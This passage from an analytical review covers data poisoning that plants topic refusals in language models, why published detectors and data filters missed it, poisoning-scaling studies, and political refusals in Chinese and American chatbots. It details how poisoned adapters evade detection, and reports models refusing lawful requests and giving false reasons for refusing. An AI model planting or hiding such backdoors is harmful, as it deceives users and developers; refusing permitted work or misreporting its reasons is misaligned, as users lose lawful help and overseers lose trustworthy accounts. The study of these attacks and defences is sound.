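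Unlike in SAI, the main model in their experiment learns nothing new, and all the refusals come from the filter. The experiment is also relevant to the argument that SAI is unrealistic, because this attacker never supplies a finished component and can influence only the examples labelled unsafe.

### Why the defences failed

Al Mamun and colleagues tested SAI against several published defences, all of which had worked against other kinds of poisoning.

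The first, PEFTGuard, is a classifier that inspects an adapter's weights. Its makers trained it on a large collection of clean and poisoned adapters, and Al Mamun and colleagues added SAI adapters with other targets to that collection. PEFTGuard then classified all ten new SAI adapters, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 12%, as clean, but it correctly flagged adapters poisoned in more familiar ways.

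Two other detectors use a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a request. One measures how strongly the model's artificial neurons respond, and the other counts how many respond above a threshold. Both are about 99% accurate at recognising attacks that depend on a trigger, a secret phrase that makes a model misbehave. Their reported accuracy for SAI was between 5% and 13%.

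These last figures are strangely low, because half the test requests were harmless ones that the model answered normally, and a detector that guessed at random would be right about half the time. The percentages probably give the share of refused requests that the detectors caught. The accompanying F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, fit this reading. If a detector catches 13% of the refused requests and raises no false alarms, its F1 score is 2 × 0.13 / (1 + 0.13) = 0.23, close to the published 0.228. If so, the detectors still failed, but they were not systematically wrong.

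The detectors' training also put them at a disadvantage. Al Mamun and colleagues trained them partly on refusals about men and partly on requests with a trigger, then tested them on refusals about the Democratic Party. The test is fair in that a defender who doesn't know the target faces the same difficulty, but it doesn't show that SAI leaves no trace in the activations. Another of their analyses found a clear trace once they knew which topic to examine. The model's internal signal for refusal was strong on requests about the Democratic Party and weak on requests about other topics.

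Filtering the training data did no better. One published method discards the examples with the highest loss, meaning those whose replies the model predicts least well, because poisoned replies are often unexpected. When Al Mamun and colleagues discarded half of a 10,000-example set in which 1% of the examples were poisoned, they removed 48% of the poisoned examples. That left 52 among 5,000, which raised the poisoned share slightly, to 1.04%. The method did not single out the poisoned apologies because a chatbot that has already learned to apologise predicts them well.

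In federated learning, the server can defend against poisoning by looking for contributions that differ from the majority. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four such defences when two of ten participants were malicious and targeted requests about the Democratic Party. With these defences, the shared model refused 91% to 97% of the targeted requests, compared with 95% to 98% without any defence. The malicious contributions were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones, so a search for outliers would have been more likely to pick out an honest participant.

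### Defences that nobody tried

These results are good evidence that tools built for other attacks may miss planted refusals. But SAI was tested against defences its inventors chose, and these did not include the most obvious one, which is to ask the finished model about many topics and compare the answers. Such a test would easily expose the main SAI models. Llama2-7B refused 93% of questions about the Democrats and about 2% of questions on an unaffected topic. If an auditor asked three questions about the party, the poisoned model would have about an 80% chance of refusing all three. A model that refuses 2% of questions independently would have a chance of less than one in 100,000.

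Work on other planted behaviour suggests that such audits would help, but not reliably. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent examples from the fine-tuning data and lets it question the model before and after training. Across 260 audits, the agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. Some harmful models looked fairly safe on a standard set of questions, and the problem appeared only when the agent adapted its questions to the particular attack. Standard questions could likewise miss SAI if the suppressed topic were as narrow as one clause of a health bill.

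Reading the training data could also expose the poisoning in a collection of this size. At the highest poisoning rate, the 10,000 examples would include at most about 1,500 refusals, and someone who extracted and read them would soon notice hundreds of apologies about one party. At 0.2%, a careful reader might still catch the suspicious apologies, although there would be at most about 20 among some 300 proper ones. Al Mamun and colleagues recommend checking refusals by hand but consider it impractical on a large scale. A developer who has downloaded the adapter without its data cannot do it at all.

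Some poisoned data is harder to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom in several models. They had another model, instructed to love the target, write short answers to ordinary requests, then removed every answer that seemed to mention or praise the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference. A language model given an exact description of the attack could identify no more than 6% of the poisoned examples, and paraphrasing every answer did not reliably stop the effect.

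Nobody has shown that a refusal can be transmitted in this way, and SAI's poisoned examples are plain apologies. Questioning the trained models was a better way to detect poisoning than inspecting the data. In the simple version of Phantom Transfer, direct questions raised suspicion in 100% of tests of poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. They were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a particular name.

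### Why a refusal is a small change

Al Mamun and colleagues offer one explanation for all the failed defences. Refusal training has already taught the model how to decline, and a refusal depends mostly on its first few words, so an attacker only has to make the model refuse a new topic. Training it to give different answers, such as fake news about the same party, requires changing the whole response.

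They express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose the original model refuses a certain request with probability p and the attacker wants it to refuse with probability α. The smallest possible change to the model's replies is:

D(α, p) = α · ln(α / p) + (1 − α) · ln((1 − α) / (1 − p))

Training can reach this minimum by raising the probability of all the model's existing refusals by the same factor and lowering the probability of its other replies. The model doesn't have to learn new wording.

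Suppose a model refuses 2% of questions about a party and gives a certain kind of false answer 0.01% of the time. To raise the refusals to 90%, an attacker needs a change of D(0.9, 0.02), or about 3.2. Raising the false answers to 90% takes a change of D(0.9, 0.0001), or about 8.0, and more if the false answers need new content.

The argument depends on the starting probabilities, however. If 30% of the model's answers already contain a mild slant that suits the attacker, making that slant appear 90% of the time requires a change of about 0.8, a quarter of what the refusals need. In their formal comparison, Al Mamun and colleagues claim that refusal also requires a smaller change than any alternative that needs new content, even if the alternative was more probable at the start, but their proof doesn't establish this. They do acknowledge in their discussion that the change needed for biased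 content depends on how far it departs from what the model would normally write. Refusals therefore let an attacker alter a model's behaviour drastically with a small change to its probabilities, but gentle propaganda may require an even smaller one.

The formula also describes changes in replies, while PEFTGuard inspects changes in weights, and the two need not be similar in size. To connect them, Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the same 100 requests twice, once with refusals and once with unfamiliar answers. The refusals took less training and changed the weights less. This fits the explanation, but the experiment was small and the alternative answers were deliberately unusual.

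*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support. It tested ways of suppressing several kinds of planted behaviour and found refusals the most resistant. The paper suggests a similar reason, that planted refusals probably reuse the mechanisms behind legitimate ones. A developer who weakens those mechanisms to remove the planted refusals may therefore also make the model less safe.

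### How much poison a larger model needs

All the models in the SAI experiments are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. Developers train larger models on far more data. The size of modern training sets would be a good defence if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, but no defence if a fixed number of examples were enough.

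Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Similarly, when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

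Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their planted preferences, which needed no trigger. The effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. A training set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

The disagreement probably arises because clean data counteract one attack more than the other. An odd trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so nothing there teaches the model to ignore it. But a general preference affects many ordinary answers, and each clean example pulls the model back towards its usual behaviour.

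A suppressed topic lies between the two. It works much like a trigger, because the model refuses only when the topic comes up, but unlike a secret phrase, it also appears in clean data. Each good answer about the Democratic Party in that data should weaken a planted refusal about the party, so attackers should need more poison for a popular topic than for an obscure one. The SAI results fit this prediction, since 20 examples were enough for one party's health policy, while far more were needed for a whole party or for men. But Al Mamun and colleagues varied the poison in training sets of roughly fixed size, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

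Two per cent of SAI's 10,000 examples is 200. In a fine-tuning set of a million examples, an attacker would still need about 200 if the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, but 20,000 if it depends on the percentage. Someone could write 200 apologies in a few days, whereas 20,000 would be hard to hide from a developer who even glanced at the data.

Poison in the pretraining data must also survive the later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and three of their four attacks had measurable effects after fine-tuning and preference training. One of the three, which is close to topic suppression, made models prefer one product to another, or state a falsehood such as that California is larger than Texas, without any trigger. In a trillion-token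 training set, 0.1% is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text to plant. The attack that made models produce gibberish survived at 0.001%. Zhang and colleagues did not plant any refusals.

More complicated behaviour may need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted harmful behaviour in a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by itself. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of tasks after the final stage of training. With 0.01% poisoned, the success rate was at most 1.4%. Declining to answer is much simpler than carrying out a harmful task, so a planted refusal would probably need less poisoned data.

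Size alone does not clearly make a model safer. Draganov and colleagues' attack affected more of its 30 targets in a model with 27 billion parameters than in one with 4 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also acquired their original four preferences. In AutoPoison, larger models were more easily trained to insert a brand name into their answers, but the middle-sized one learned to refuse fastest. The missing experiment is fairly simple. It would plant the same refusals about a common topic and a rare one, and keep their number constant while increasing the clean data a hundredfold.

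## Political refusals in Chinese models

Chinese developers build political refusals into their own products because published rules require them to. An outsider who poisons training data, by contrast, has to hide the refusals from the developer. Although the Chinese rules are public, the word lists and test questions that companies use to apply them are not, and a user whose request is refused may never learn which rule was responsible.

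### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English translation reproduced by AGORA), took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image" or undermines social stability. The same list covers terrorism, obscenity and false information, so companies deal with political and ordinary safety requirements together.

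Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese models before release, but the actual requirement is narrower. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts organisations that develop models without offering them there. A company could therefore make a less restricted model only for foreigners, but most companies probably want Chinese customers too, and training one model is cheaper than training two.

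Providers are liable for a chatbot's output as if they had produced it themselves. When they discover illegal content, Article 14 requires them to stop generating it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities, so one offending answer can lead to new refusal training. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and providers that commit a crime can be prosecuted.

The authorities enforce the rules. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) cites reports that two sites had to close in July 2023 for offering generative AI without meeting legal requirements. According to the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. The law firm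 Merits & Tree's bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in the first phase of a similar 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items. These totals cover illegal content of every kind, so they don't show how much was political.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 registered services at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered locally because they run on a model already on the list, and they must show users which model they use.

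The regulator still cites the 2023 Measures as the basis for registration. Separate rules for AI services that imitate human companionship came into force in July 2026. China's economic planners say they are speeding up work on a general AI law.

### What the technical standard tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, contains the practical detail. It took effect in November 2025 and developed from a February 2024 technical document. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies subject to the standard helped draft it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu.

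The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of core socialist values, and nine are forms of discrimination. A provider prepares four collections to test for them:

| Collection | Minimum size | Updated | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | Weekly | Cover the 17 political and discrimination risks |
| General test questions | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% of sampled replies contain none of the 31 risks |
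| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refusal rate of at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | Refusal rate of at most 5% |

An assessor draws at least 300 questions from the collection that the model should refuse and at least 300 from the collection that it should answer. If each sample has 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first and no more than 15 of the second. These limits are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires providers to make their models refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and adds that "all other questions shall be answered".

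The limit on over-refusal is unusual and, as written, sensible. The questions a model should answer must include some about China's system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by having its model refuse everything about China.

The limit is easy to satisfy, though. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Bratislava, points out that the companies most likely write these questions themselves, so a model can pass while refusing many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject. The collection needs at least 500 questions, of which only 20 must be about history. With a collection of that size, a model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would have a refusal rate of 4%. In a random sample of 300, it would refuse about 12 questions and stay within the limit of 15 roughly 95% of the time.

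It is also unclear how strictly the authorities apply the standard. The letters GB/T mark it as recommended rather than compulsory, but CEIAS says it is more than advice because providers must submit test questions to get approval. CSET's editors doubt that the stricter parts are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

### Why companies refuse more than the law asks

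A simple calculation shows how strong a company's incentive to refuse lawful questions can be. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of getting the company into trouble, which would cost it F, and that a refusal costs r in lost goodwill. The company does better to refuse whenever:

p × F > r, or p > r / F

If getting into trouble is 10,000 times as bad for the company as disappointing one user, it should refuse any question with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing trouble. Almost every question near that threshold has a lawful answer.

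Vague laws add to the incentive to refuse. Nobody can say in advance exactly what harms the nation's image, so answering a great many questions about China carries some legal risk. The company also can't fully control the answer, because a language model may reply differently each time and sometimes produces forbidden content in response to an innocent question. A company that can't be sure its model will answer a question about Tibet safely may therefore prefer that the model refuse.

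The 5% limit and competition for users give companies some reason to refuse less often. But the limit applies to an average over a few hundred questions that the company probably wrote, while a single answer can bring a penalty at any time.

Ablove and colleagues argue that refusal training is too unreliable to satisfy strict legal controls, so companies add filters outside the model. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive queries to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba, asking each query five times in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Across the five services, they found filters that act when the user sends a question, when the service searches the web, and when the model produces its reply. Filters on questions behaved very consistently, but filters on replies did not. In some cases the model had produced a nearly complete answer, which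 had already reached the user's computer, before a separate program blocked it.

Such filters can block questions that aren't politically sensitive. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested language models on questions about companies' annual reports. Three DeepSeek models all refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo, although Nintendo's report contains nothing politically sensitive and no law required anyone to withhold the company's finances. The same model answered all 20 through another company's service, which suggests that Moonshot's filter was responsible. Such refusals were rare among 23,736 attempts with eight Chinese models.

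### Pan and Xu's comparison

The most thorough comparison of Chinese and foreign models is the study by Pan and Xu, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They tested four Chinese models and five American ones. Pan and Xu put together 145 questions in June 2023, all of the form "Please tell me about", followed by a person, event, organisation or law. They took the subjects from three sources:

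- events that the Chinese government had censored on social media;
- events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022;
- pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015.

The researchers asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time. They prompted the models in Chinese and English, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese and could not always run 100 times. The table gives the results for the Chinese prompts. A range means the result varied with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are.

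| Model | Country | Year | Refusal rate | Completely inaccurate answers | Average length without refusals (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 8% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 21–23% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 18% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 9% | 447 |
| Llama 2, uncensored version | US | 2023 | 2.8% | Not measured | 328 |
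| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | 1.6–2.4% | 10–11% | 382–390 |
| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | 1.3% | Not measured | 318 |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 6–7% | 513–518 |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0–0.1% | 8% | 965–998 |

The gap in refusals is too large to be chance. Repeating the questions 100 times makes each model's refusal rate on them precise but doesn't add new subjects, so Pan and Xu treated the 145 questions as the sample in their statistical analysis. Every Chinese model, even ChatGLM, still refused significantly more often than GPT-3.5.

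Results on the other two measures, accuracy and answer length, were less uniform. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were no less accurate than GPT-4, while DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did much worse. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, but ChatGLM's were longer than those of GPT-4 and both versions of Llama 2.

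BaiChuan refused most often when asked about democratic movements, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Ethnic issues came next, followed by protests and association, then religion, sovereignty and freedom of expression. It refused few questions about historical events or China's leaders and their policies. The other Chinese models followed much the same order.

At least some of these refusals were covert. ChatGLM would decline with the message "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". That can't be the real reason for refusing to identify a journalist, because the fact that she is a journalist is objective information.

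### Rival explanations

Pan and Xu suspect that regulation caused the gap, but they consider several alternatives.

One possible explanation is training data. Chinese developers train on more Chinese text than foreign developers do, and decades of censorship have removed many events from that text. A model could therefore fail to discuss a protest because its training data contained little about it. If this were the whole explanation, Chinese models should refuse much less in English. Pan and Xu found that both Chinese and foreign models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models.

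This makes training data an unlikely explanation for the entire gap. It could still be a partial cause, because a model can carry what it learned in one language into another, and a developer may use the same refusal training for both. Regulation also affects the training data, since the current standard calls for companies to reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

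Another possibility is that Chinese companies had less money, computing power or expertise, so their models failed at difficult questions. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on which the government permits discussion or publishes its own account. These include questions about Xi Jinping, the Great Famine and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Generally incapable models would have struggled with these questions too, but Chinese models refused them far less often, and the gap with foreign models shrank. Answers were also similar in length, except for GPT-4o's, which were much longer.

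The less sensitive subjects in this test are also better known. A model's training data probably contains a great deal about Mao Zedong and very little about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so a short reply that honestly admits ignorance counts as a refusal. Some of the gap may therefore reflect missing knowledge. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the differences between topics well, though, because the Tiananmen protests are among the most famous events tested and belong to the category that BaiChuan refused most.

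Market demand is harder to rule out. Pan and Xu use the same 30 questions to argue against it, since a general difference in what customers want should also affect answers about ordinary subjects. But Chinese customers might specifically want a chatbot that avoids politically dangerous topics. A bank in Shanghai, for example, would be unlikely to want a customer-service assistant that discussed Falun Gong. The test can't distinguish this preference from direct compliance, and the bank's preference may itself come from fear of the authorities.

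The timing of the refusals also fits the regulatory explanation. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect, and it refused 10% of questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the Chinese models released afterwards. Foreign models changed little over the same period. But this evidence depends on a single early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its low refusal rate just as well.

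Pan and Xu's caution about cause and effect is justified, because they compared models from different companies, each at one time, and never observed the same model with and without the regulation. Better evidence would come from comparing versions of a model that one company sold in China and abroad, or from testing one product repeatedly as a new rule took effect.

Regulation is still the best explanation for much of the gap. The current standard requires models to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions, so Chinese rules clearly cause some refusals, but it is uncertain how many of the refusals in this study they caused. The 2023 models came out before the standard and its predecessor, when companies had only the general wording of the Measures and older censorship law to go by.

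The study is also narrower in scope than its title suggests. Pan and Xu used a program to send their questions directly to the models, so they may have missed restrictions that ordinary users meet. In manual tests, they found that some services shut down and deleted whole conversations, and they mention that users might have their accounts suspended after repeated blocked questions. They also used only one wording for each question, though a model might be more likely to refuse a request about "the pro-democracy activist Ai Weiwei" than one that calls him an artist.

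### Newer models

Seven of the nine models Pan and Xu studied date from 2023, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese model from 2025, so the refusal rates they report are a poor guide to current products.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) counted refusals across three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each model received 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese on eight topics, including Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, refused one prompt, and Qwen3, from April 2025, refused four. Two versions of Qwen3.5, from February 2026, refused none. The models were small and there were very few prompts, so a change of three or four refusals could be partly due to chance. Qwen3.5's answers also followed the official line even more closely than those of its predecessors, so the fall to zero does not mean that Qwen stopped suppressing these topics.

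Vision-language models show a similar decline in refusals. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11% of prompts about politically sensitive images. The newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1%, less than any of the non-Chinese models.

Frank also tested a wider selection of 46 models, 38 of which returned usable results, on prompts about subjects sensitive in China and parallel prompts about Western events. With eight prompts of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones. With 32 of each, the gap was only 9 points. Baidu's Ernie censored the Chinese subjects 50 points less often with the smaller set and 74 points more often with the larger one, so an auditor who used only eight prompts of each kind would have singled out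 the wrong model.

The largest drops in current models appear when users ask for help with writing. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models in July 2026 to write social media posts based on various claims. As a control, it included factually grounded claims critical of China and compared them with harmless political claims. Compliance was lower for the claims critical of China, by 78 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 64 for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi's provider blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could reply. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was the exception among the Chinese models, which shows that a Chinese developer can release a competitive model without this sharp drop.

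These figures measure lost compliance, which can include softened posts as well as refusals. Liu and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, using requests that were identical except for the country named. Four current Chinese models refused 71% to 99% of the English requests about China.

Frank's results conflict less with these two than they appear to. Most of Frank's prompts are requests to discuss a subject, and a developer can train a model to answer those with the official account. That works less well when a user requests a post criticising the Chinese government, because a post praising it would obviously not be what the user asked for. Developers of newer models may therefore have replaced refusals only where an approved answer is available. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving the same models both kinds of request on the same topics.

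## Unequal refusals in models from outside China

Several American models refuse most requests for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, though American law does not require companies to shield him from criticism. The same models write a flyer against Britain's King Charles III every time. Models also refuse more often when a request mentions certain nationalities or religions, and sometimes when the user seems to hold certain political views.

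### Criticism of governments

The best evidence on governments comes from an Oversight Board study published in July 2026. In March that year, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two of the models came from DeepSeek, the only Chinese company among the six.

The Board chose ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them. In each place the Board picked four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It then made seven requests about each target:

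- a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick;
- yes-or-no opinions on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to protest against it, and whether the user should support it;
- an argument justifying violence against the target, and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

The Board sent each request to each model five times, making 14,000 attempts, and received 13,524 replies. The other attempts failed for technical reasons.

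The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions, and 14% of those about permissive ones. The table shows the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Company | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
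| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of the permissive requests and 66% of the restrictive ones. Without DeepSeek's two models, the averages would be about 16% and 34%, so DeepSeek is not responsible for the gap.

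GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but treated the two kinds of jurisdiction almost equally. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so a company-wide policy probably does not explain Gemini 3 Pro's refusals.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences among models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27, because the sample contains only ten jurisdictions.

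The models refused 41% of requests for opinions for both kinds of jurisdiction. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost never refused these requests, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash often did. The Board thinks developers probably chose whether their models should give political opinions at all. The models also refused requests involving violence at similar rates, 94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones, though Grok 4 Fast refused 61% and 89%.

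The opinions themselves did differ. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 133 of the 232 replies that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones. Much of that advice seems to reflect concern for the user's safety rather than approval of the government.

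### Which leaders the models protected

The clearest differences appear in the flyers about named leaders. The table shows how many of five requests three of the models refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
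| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also refused every flyer about King Sihamoni of Cambodia.

Some of these results do not match local speech law. Turkey punishes criticism of its authorities, yet two of the three models wrote every flyer about Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech well, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate for critical material, above Turkey's. China had the highest rate, which *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports as 45%. The New Humanitarian names Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as the others with the highest rates.

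Taiwan's position was largely due to Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%. Perhaps these models learned to treat Taiwan as a dangerous subject because of China's claim to it, but the study can't confirm this.

Most models also refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. A flyer has more collective-action potential, meaning it does more to help people organise, and several refusals mentioned protest or unrest. But a limerick is also a joke, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collective action.

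### Why a model's reasons are weak evidence

Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help, while other models gave reasons. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting the monarchy. DeepSeek-V3 declined to criticise the Saudi government partly because of "international norms regarding interference in sovereign states". Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer about Erdoğan, claiming a general rule against flyers targeting world leaders that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all ten flyers about Trump and King Charles.

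Every model except Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash produced some replies with the claim that it could not target particular leaders, and other replies that did target particular leaders.

A model generates an explanation for a refusal in the same way as any other text. If its training contained many refusals that mention safety or company policy, it will tend to mention them too, whatever caused the particular refusal. It can do this without an accurate record of its own training. The explanation may still be right, and it may contain clues about the training data, but it needs checking against the model's behaviour.

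Claude Sonnet 4's rule fails that check. Gemini 3 Pro's legal explanation is more plausible, since the model refused most flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings and none about the British one. But if it generally obeyed foreign speech laws, it should also have refused requests about Erdoğan. Showing that a stated reason is false doesn't reveal the true one.

### Limits of the Board's study

The Board's flyer requests are not an ideal test of censorship-by-proxy. They describe a protest taking place in the country concerned and never mention Australia. The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, but the model probably never received that address and might reasonably respond as if the user were in Bangkok. Concern for the user's safety could therefore explain some of the refusals. A request for a flyer to hand out in Brisbane would be a better test. This problem applies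 less to the limerick requests, which mention no protest.

The study is also limited in other ways. It used only one wording for each of the seven requests, and the Board deliberately chose countries at the two extremes, with none in between. All the requests were in English, which keeps differences in language ability from distorting the comparison, but the results don't show what someone asking in Thai would get. The models are also no longer current. The one the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4 was version 4.5, from September 2025.

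Meta funds the Board, although the money passes through a trust that Meta does not control. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned a review from an outside firm, Duco Advisors. Meta's model, Llama 4 Maverick, had one of the larger gaps, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying.

The causes are unknown, but the Board suspects that weak associations in training data produced some of the gaps and later training produced the more consistent ones. It asks companies to disclose any government pressure on their models. Several AI companies did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the findings (Tang, 2026, *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*). Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate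 censorship.

### How a model can inherit a taboo

Governments can influence a model without contacting its developer, by influencing its training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traced this process in most detail for China.

Researchers compared 189 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open collection of training text, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the documents shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of them.

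Waight and colleagues then gave Meta's Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on the scripted articles. After training on only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

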